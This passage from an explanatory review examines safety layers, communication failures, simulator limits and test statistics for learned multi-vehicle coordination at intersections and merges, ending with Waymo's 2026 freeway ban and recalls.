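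In a final test, filtered policies replaced all 1,264 human drivers in recordings from the Aachen roundabout. The median journey fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, with no collisions in 115 kilometres. Most of the time saved came from entering the roundabout sooner. Human drivers had an even chance of entering ahead of a car 3.9 seconds away, while the learned policies had an even chance at 1.4 seconds. The filter contains no right-of-way rule, so cars already on the roundabout sometimes had to brake for one entering, in one example from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second. Human drivers on the roundabout would not expect to have to brake for an entering car, and the filter's proof does not cover human drivers.

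### Checking vehicles in order of priority

A supervisor can also check vehicles one at a time. Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, designed one for vehicles that join a highway from a ramp 100 metres long, with simulated human drivers among them. It could run on a roadside unit. Each automated vehicle gets a priority score:

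- 0.5 if it is on the ramp
- plus the fraction of the ramp it has covered
- plus −ln(gap ÷ 1.2*v*), which is higher the closer it is to the vehicle in front
- plus a tiny random number, which breaks ties.

Suppose vehicles A and B are 80 and 40 metres along the ramp, and each is 1.2 seconds behind the vehicle in front. A scores 1.3 and B scores 0.9. C, on the highway, is 0.6 seconds behind the vehicle in front and scores 0.69. The order is therefore A, B, C.

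The supervisor then works through the list:

1. It predicts the first vehicle's path under its proposed action. It predicts human drivers with standard formulas and assumes that automated vehicles lower on the list repeat their last action.
2. If the path comes too close to another vehicle's, it substitutes the action with the largest safety margin.
3. It treats that vehicle's path as settled and moves on to the next.

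Six vehicles with five actions each have 15,625 joint actions, but checking the vehicles one at a time means considering at most 30 actions. Liu and colleagues' "safety inspector" for intersections also checks vehicles in order of priority.

In heavy traffic, with four to six automated vehicles and three to five human drivers, the result depended on how far ahead the supervisor looked.

| Steps predicted | Collision rate | Average speed (m/s) |
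|---|---|---|
| **No supervisor** | 16% | 21.7 |
| **3** | 14% | 22.5 |
| **6** | 3% | 22.6 |
| **7 to 9** | 0% | 22.6–23.0 |
| **10** | 3% | 22.5 |
| **12 to 14** | 5% | 21.3–21.8 |

A supervisor that predicts only a few steps ahead may detect a conflict too late. Predicting too far ahead also seems to cause problems, which the team attributes to growing errors in the predictions of human drivers. Each figure appears to come from about 90 tests, so the difference between 0% and 3% could be chance, but the drop from 16% to 0% is too large to be chance. The supervisor was also active during training, so the improvement includes its effect on what the vehicles learned.

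Unlike the look-ahead filter, this supervisor has no safety proof. When every action leads to a predicted conflict, it picks the one with the largest margin.

### Constrained and leader–follower training

Constrained training keeps the cost of collisions separate from the reward. The algorithm maximises the expected reward J(π) subject to

G(π) ≤ *d*,

where G is the expected total cost and *d* is a limit set by the designer. A common way to do this is to maximise

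J(π) − μ [ G(π) − *d* ]

and raise the multiplier μ for as long as the cost is above the limit. Suppose a collision costs 5 and the limit is 0.1. If vehicles collide in 10% of runs, the expected cost is 0.5, ignoring discounting, so μ rises. It stops rising once collisions are down to 2% of runs.

The designer no longer has to guess the right penalty, but the constraint still applies only to an average. To enforce a limit of one crash in a million runs, the algorithm would have to estimate an average that small, which is the problem raised in the 2016 argument.

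*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng and Gu, 2024) combines constraints with a leader–follower game. The leader picks its best action given how the follower will respond, and the follower then picks its best response. This determines which car goes first in the two-car crossing game. If the leader goes, the follower gets −100 by going and 0 by yielding, so it yields and the leader gets 1. If the leader yields, the follower goes and the leader gets 0, so the leader does better by going.

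In a two-vehicle merge in HighwayEnv, vehicles trained this way had no collisions once training had converged. A leader–follower method without the constraint had a collision rate of about 10%. At an intersection, the constrained method did only slightly better than other constrained methods. The leader usually received more reward than the follower, and the designers chose in advance which vehicle would lead. Two vehicles meeting on a public road would first have to agree on which one leads, which is the same problem as agreeing on which one goes first.

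### What the guarantees assume

A safety layer can only act on what the vehicle detects or receives. Xu and colleagues assume that all vehicles share their exact positions, speeds and routes by radio without delay. Their filter keeps vehicles at least 10 centimetres apart, a distance a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in 7 milliseconds. A real system would need much larger margins, which would reduce the time saved at the roundabout.

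The layer also needs accurate limits for its own vehicle. In the worked example for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the rear car brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If a wet road reduces this to 3, the car needs another 18 metres to stop.

Other road users must also stay within the assumed limits. If the front car in that example can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the minimum distance should be 45.4 metres, not 40.4. Allowing for braking of any strength would mean treating every car ahead as if it were already stationary, which would increase the distance to 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values. They also point out that a car surrounded by others on a highway cannot stop one of them from hitting it, so they aim only to ensure that an automated vehicle never causes a crash.

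Finally, the vehicles need compatible rules. In the look-ahead filter, each vehicle in a pair gets a share of the distance by which the two may move closer, and the shares must add up to 100%. If the pair may come 5 metres closer but two companies' filters each allow their own vehicle 70% of that, the vehicles could come 7 metres closer, and the proof no longer holds.

### When every vehicle stops safely

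A parked car satisfies all of these safety conditions, so they don't ensure that traffic keeps moving. The look-ahead filter's guarantee relies on braking to a standstill, so it would still hold if every vehicle stopped and never moved again. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, two cars that stop nose to nose in a car park may each drive only away from the other. This rule prevents a collision but doesn't determine which car should back up, so the standoff can continue.

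Suppose two cars are due to reach a crossing at the same moment but must arrive at least 2 seconds apart. If each car's safety layer independently delays it by 2 seconds, they are still due to arrive together, so both slow down again and may keep doing so until they stop. *Energy-efficient Merging of Connected and Automated Vehicles using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar case, in which two closely matched merging vehicles slow down together instead of one going ahead.

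A priority order keeps vehicles from getting stuck waiting for each other, because only one of them has to wait. The ramp supervisor uses a random number to break exact ties. The reward also gives vehicles some incentive to keep moving, since a vehicle loses more points the closer it gets to the end of the ramp without merging.

A joint constraint applies to the pair instead of to each car:

| t_A − t_B | ≥ 2 seconds.

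Delaying either car by 2 seconds satisfies the constraint, and the other doesn't have to slow down. But the two solutions are equally good, so the cars must choose the same one. In the merging study, each vehicle runs its own copy of a central controller that computes everyone's actions. This works if all the copies receive the same data and break ties the same way. *Towards Safe Autonomous Intersection Management* (2024) describes a single computer at the intersection that gives each arriving vehicle a safe corridor in space and time, taking into account the vehicles it has already scheduled. This is close to a reservation system that breaks ties by arrival order.

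Solving for all vehicles jointly takes more computing. When Xu and colleagues replaced the separate filters with one central filter, each step took 81 milliseconds instead of 13, and with 20 or more vehicles the filter could no longer finish within the tenth of a second between decisions. Collisions stayed at zero. About the same number of vehicles got through, probably because the learned policies, which were trained with rewards for progress and penalties for deadlocks, already kept traffic moving.

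## Do the results hold with real radios, vehicles and roads?

In most simulations, vehicles receive exact information, brake instantly and drive on dry roads. For example, the look-ahead filter that prevented every collision in Xu and colleagues' tests received every vehicle's position by radio without delay. On a real street, messages can arrive late or not at all, brakes take time to act, and a police officer's hand signals can override the usual rules.

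### Late, lost and stale messages

A late message describes where a vehicle was a moment ago. When a message never arrives, the receiver has only the previous one, which keeps getting older. If a car doing 50 km/h sends ten messages a second and half of them go missing at random, the receiver will have missed the last five about 3% of the time. By then the receiver's information is half a second old, and the car has moved 7 metres. Real losses tend to come in bursts, such as when a lorry blocks the signal, so long gaps are more common than in this example.

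The worst case is two vehicles acting on different information. Suppose A and B approach a crossing, and A has priority. A sends a message that it will stop, then a second message that it will go. If B receives only the first, it enters the crossing, and A also enters on the assumption that B will give way.

Asking for confirmation doesn't fully solve this. If B confirms, it can't verify that A received the confirmation, and confirming the confirmation has the same problem. This is the two generals problem, and no number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain. But a rule can still keep the cars apart if it makes them wait by default. In Dresner and Stone's system, a car may enter the intersection only with a confirmed reservation, so a lost message causes only delay.

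### How SIGN-MAPPO copes with a bad connection

SIGN-MAPPO, the system Fan and colleagues published in October 2026, lets vehicles keep driving on old information. Each connected vehicle stores the latest valid record it has received of every other vehicle, and the latest "stop" or "go" from each connected one, with the time it was sent. A roadside unit supplies the records of human drivers. Ten times a second, the connected vehicle at the front of each lane goes through these steps:

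1. It builds a graph of the traffic from its own stored records, with up to three vehicles per lane and links between those whose routes cross.
2. A small neural network looks at how each human driver has been moving and estimates whether that driver will enter the intersection within the next second.
3. The policy, an attention network that all the connected vehicles share, chooses "stop" or "go", and the vehicle broadcasts its choice.
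4. The vehicle ranks all the "go" requests it knows about and works down the list, keeping each one that doesn't conflict with a request it has already kept. If its own request fails, or a human driver seems likely to be in the way, it stops.

The ranking gives 40% of its weight to waiting time, 30% to traffic on the vehicle's own approach, 20% to how that traffic compares with traffic on conflicting approaches, and 10% to closeness to the stop line. If the vehicles reject every request and a queue builds up, a further check may let one vehicle go.

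Since each vehicle makes its own list, two vehicles with different records can still both decide to go. They have many chances to correct this, because a car travelling at 50 km/h makes about 40 decisions in the last 55 metres before the stop line.

The main test used the traffic simulator SUMO, with 90 vehicles per run. Half were connected, and the human drivers were hesitant, normal or aggressive in equal numbers. The table gives averages over 45 runs.

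| Method | Vehicles that got through | Vehicles that collided | Average time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SIGN-MAPPO** | 97.5% | 0.10% | 35.3 s |
| **Earlier learned controller for mixed traffic** | 92.6% | 0% | 52.9 s |
| **Rule based on arrival times** | 100% | 0.20% | 97.5 s |
| **First come, first served** | 92.3% | 1.17% | 58.2 s |
| **MAPPO with a plain network** | 74.6% | 3.89% | 31.1 s |
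| **MAPPO with attention** | 73.0% | 6.68% | 30.0 s |
| **Every connected vehicle always goes** | 70.0% | 6.56% | 30.4 s |

The short times in the last three rows mean little because they cover only the vehicles that got through. More surprisingly, learning by itself added very little here, as MAPPO with attention did hardly better than a rule of always going.

The results don't clearly show which of the three safest methods is safest, because over 45 runs a collision rate of 0.10% is about four vehicles and 0.20% is about eight. SIGN-MAPPO's advantage over these methods is that it had both few collisions and short crossing times. The first-come rule is much simpler than a full reservation system, so its collisions are not evidence against reservations.

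When Fan and colleagues stopped the vehicles from announcing their choices, the collision rate rose from 0.10% to 1.22%, and the share that got through fell to 90.8%. Removing the predictions about human drivers had a smaller effect. In traffic with many hesitant drivers, the collision rate rose from 0.09% to 0.34% and crossing took 6 seconds longer. The network that makes these predictions missed about one in nine entries into the intersection.

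#### What happens as the connection gets worse

The team then delayed the vehicle records by 30 to 180 milliseconds or dropped 10% to 50% of them, without retraining the policy. Crossing times rose by about one to two standard deviations, a measure of how much they normally vary between runs. The share of vehicles that collided and the share that got through barely changed. In a second set of tests, with the records already 60 milliseconds late and 3% of them missing, delaying or dropping the "stop" and "go" messages made little further difference.

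This is encouraging, but standard deviations are a poor unit for rare events because they can make a large increase look small. Suppose two of the 45 runs each contain one collision between two cars. The average collision rate is then 0.10%, with a standard deviation of 0.46 percentage points. An increase of a third of a standard deviation would add 0.15 points, more than doubling the collision rate.

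The simulated radio conditions were also fairly mild. The longest delay was under a fifth of a second, and no test included a connection loss lasting several seconds. Decisions were a tenth of a second apart, so shorter delays had to be rounded at random. A 30-millisecond delay, for example, became no delay 70% of the time and a tenth of a second otherwise.

Human drivers reduced performance much more than the radio did. In one test, 70% of them were aggressive, and every 12 to 22 seconds one did something abrupt, such as braking hard or forcing a lane change. The collision rate was 8.42%, compared with 0.10% in similarly heavy traffic without these conditions. All the vehicles still counted as getting through, so that measure evidently includes vehicles that had collided.

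### False messages

In Fan and colleagues' system, vehicles treat every message as true. Since waiting time counts for 40% of the ranking, a company could get its vehicles through sooner by having them overstate how long they have waited. Vehicles can also send false messages by mistake. A car whose satellite position is off by 4 metres may report that it is in the next lane.

Digital signatures, the basic defence, let a receiver check that a message came from a certified sender and wasn't altered on the way. A signed timestamp stops an attacker from replaying an old message. But a certified car can still send a signed message that is wrong.

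A receiver can also check whether a message is plausible. If a car's reported position moves 40 metres in half a second, the car would have to be travelling at 80 metres per second, so at least one of the two reports is false. Cameras and radar can confirm that a reported car exists, and a neighbouring vehicle can time how long it has waited. These checks do not detect an invented car that moves at a normal speed behind a building. If investigators later identify the sender, they can withdraw its certificate.

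The best protection is probably to limit what a message can make a vehicle do. Messages could make a vehicle more cautious, but it would never enter a space unless its own sensors confirmed that the space was clear. False messages could then hold up traffic, but they could not by themselves send a car into another's path. The vehicle would lose some of the benefit of V2X at blind corners, where messages are most useful.

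### When the central computer fails

The danger when a controller fails depends on how much of the driving it controls. Cars that need a reservation to enter the intersection stay out. MAPS vehicles lose the four numbers that guide them, and they drove very badly when those numbers were all zero. Yu and colleagues' roadside unit sends steering and braking commands, so if it failed, a car halfway through a turn would need its own driving software to take over at once.

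Vehicles first have to notice that the controller has failed. Suppose it sends ten signals a second, and a vehicle assumes it has failed after missing five in a row. If 10% of signals go missing at random, each vehicle will raise a false alarm about once every three hours, and if 50% go missing, about once every six seconds. Waiting for more missed signals reduces false alarms, but a car doing 50 km/h travels another 14 metres for each extra second it waits.

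The vehicles may also notice at different times, so one could still be crossing on a reservation while another has begun to treat the intersection as a four-way stop. To prevent this, vehicles with confirmed reservations could complete their crossings while all the others stay out until the last possible reservation has expired. A backup controller would also have to wait until then unless it had an up-to-date copy of the reservations.

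### What the simulators leave out

The four simulators that appear most often in this research make different simplifications. These are their usual settings, which researchers can extend.

| Simulator | What it is good for | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **HighwayEnv** | Very fast tests of lane changes and crossings | Tyre grip, slow brakes and sensor errors |
| **SUMO** | Traffic across whole road networks | Steering and tyre physics; a lane change often takes a single step |
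| **MetaDrive** | Large numbers of varied road layouts, with basic vehicle physics | Realistic sensor errors and street scenes |
| **CARLA** | Cameras, laser ranging, weather and detailed vehicle physics | Some of the messiness of real images and sensor data |

In all four simulators, the other drivers usually follow formulas or scripts, so a more detailed simulator is not necessarily a better test of coordination. A study can also leave the simulator's detail unused, as Gigaflow's did by giving its policy other vehicles' exact positions instead of camera images.

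Even small omissions can make a learned policy brake too late. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in 33 metres. If its brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, it needs 39 metres. If a wet road also limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, it needs 56 metres. A policy that had learned to start braking 35 metres before a crossing would overshoot in the last two cases.

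Designers can randomly vary the brakes, road grip and sensor errors during training so that the policy can't rely on one value for each. This helps with differences the designers have thought of.

### Tests with physical vehicles

In *Risk-Aware Multi-Task Hybrid-Attention Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2026) used miniature vehicles to test a learned method for intersections without signals. An attention network estimates how surrounding vehicles affect each driving task, and training draws more often on successful runs of the harder tasks. In risky parts of the intersection, a separate corrector predicts what nearby traffic will do and adjusts the vehicle's decision.

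The method outperformed others in simulation, and the team reports that tests with miniature vehicles confirmed its effectiveness. Their summary doesn't give the number of runs or collisions in those tests, so it is better evidence that the method can run on physical hardware than that it is safe. The *COIN* demonstration with eight small robots is even weaker evidence, because the robots followed paths already worked out in simulation.

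Miniature vehicles test some things that simulators leave out, such as wheel slip, delayed motor response and dropped radio messages. But their stopping distance shrinks more than their size. A full-size car travelling at 14 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in 14 metres. A one-tenth-scale model travelling at a tenth of that speed, with the same tyre grip, stops in 14 centimetres, which corresponds to only 1.4 metres at full size. The model can therefore correct a bad decision far later than a real car could.

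Driving the model faster corrects its stopping distance but distorts time. At 4.4 metres per second, it stops in the correct 1.4 metres and covers the scaled distance about three times as quickly as a real car. A radio delay of 0.1 seconds then matters as much as a 0.3-second delay on the road.

There is less evidence from full-size vehicles. When the shuttle abandoned an overtake on a real road, it was the only learning vehicle involved. Liu and colleagues ran their intersection decision software on real vehicle computers, which tests whether the software is fast enough but not whether cars can carry out its decisions.

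A sensible next step would be to put one real car on an empty track and feed it simulated traffic by radio. Its brakes, computer and connection would be real, but the car would have nothing to hit if it made a mistake. Two real cars with safety drivers could then meet at low speed, in some runs with the radio switched off partway through.

### How much do tests without collisions prove?

Suppose a vehicle has a probability *p* of colliding in each test. The probability of no collisions in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest collision rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

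(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the statistical rule of three, if no collisions occur in n tests, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The main MAPS result had no collisions in 100 tests, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found none in 1,000 tests at each of their T-junctions, so the rate there could be as high as about 0.3%. The rule also applies to distance. Xu and colleagues' filtered policies drove 115 kilometres around the simulated roundabout without a collision, so the true rate could be as high as about one every 38 kilometres.

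The tests have to be independent. The earlier controller in Fan and colleagues' comparison had no collisions among 4,050 vehicles, which suggests a collision rate of at most 0.07% if each vehicle counts as one test. But those vehicles shared 45 runs, and if each run counts as one test, up to 6.7% of runs could still contain a collision.

American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, according to the figure Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used for Gigaflow. A car that met one unsignalised crossing per kilometre and collided at 3% of them would crash every 33 kilometres, about 25,000 times as often as those drivers.

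This comparison is only rough, because researchers fill their tests with conflicts, whereas a real car often reaches a crossing when nobody else is there. Simulators also record every contact, and in some studies every near miss, while drivers don't report many minor bumps to the police. To convert one rate into the other, researchers would need to know how often real vehicles meet conflicts like the ones in their tests.

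Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo claims its robotaxis have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers. These percentages are differences in crash rates on public roads, so neither can be compared with a collision rate per simulated crossing.

A large fleet can gather this kind of evidence quickly. To show with 95% confidence that it crashes no more often than American drivers, it would need to drive about 2.5 million kilometres without a police-reported crash. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts Waymo's fleet at 4,488 vehicles, so each would have to drive only about 550 kilometres, or 55,000 kilometres for a type of crash 100 times as rare.

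### What driverless services show

Robotaxis show that software can drive in ordinary city traffic without anyone at the wheel. But the companies have not shown that their vehicles learned to coordinate with one another through multi-agent reinforcement learning, so robotaxis are not known to be a test of that method. A low crash rate is also little evidence that they avoid standoffs like those in Austin, which block a street without causing a crash.

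Automated vehicles with a good overall record can still perform poorly in unusual situations. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

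The department pointed to two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280, where highway patrol cars were holding back traffic so that officers could clear debris. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes how the car edged towards a gap and hesitated before a patrol car swerved across to block it. The highway patrol had not been in contact with Waymo, so the officers had to improvise.

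Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips across the United States. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five affected areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel. California has set no date for lifting its ban. It first wants proof that the vehicles can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

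#### A problem that came back

Waymo had already tried to fix its vehicles' trouble with construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company describes six events in Phoenix in April, when vehicles drove past signs closing a ramp, and seven in the Bay Area on a single day in May, when they drove between cones. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

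Rivers reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. Waymo issued a new recall on 19 November covering all 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November, it had no permanent fix and was keeping the vehicles off freeways.

These events also show why test results from a fleet are not independent. Seven vehicles entered construction lanes on the same day because they ran the same software and probably faced much the same situation. Seven human drivers would be less likely to all make the same mistake at once.

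It is also unclear whether an earlier update meant to stop Waymos from passing school buses with flashing red lights worked. Most of the violations occurred after the company said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Federal investigators are now looking into the update's effectiveness.

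#### Following a police officer's directions

Waymo's other recall in November concerned intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer, and the car was involved in a collision. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it announced the recall.

Here the vehicle had to rely on old information, much like a connected car that has stopped receiving messages. For safety, an order to stop should stay in force after the officer disappears behind a bus, until someone gives a new signal. But a wave to proceed should expire within a few seconds, because the officer may since have waved on somebody else.

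Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the traffic break and the hand signals are both difficult because driving is a social activity as well as a matter of following rules. Most drivers who have never seen a traffic break would still hang back behind a patrol car weaving across the lanes. Nobody in the simulated intersections in this research can change the rules partway through a run, so a policy trained in them has no chance to learn when its usual convention no longer applies.
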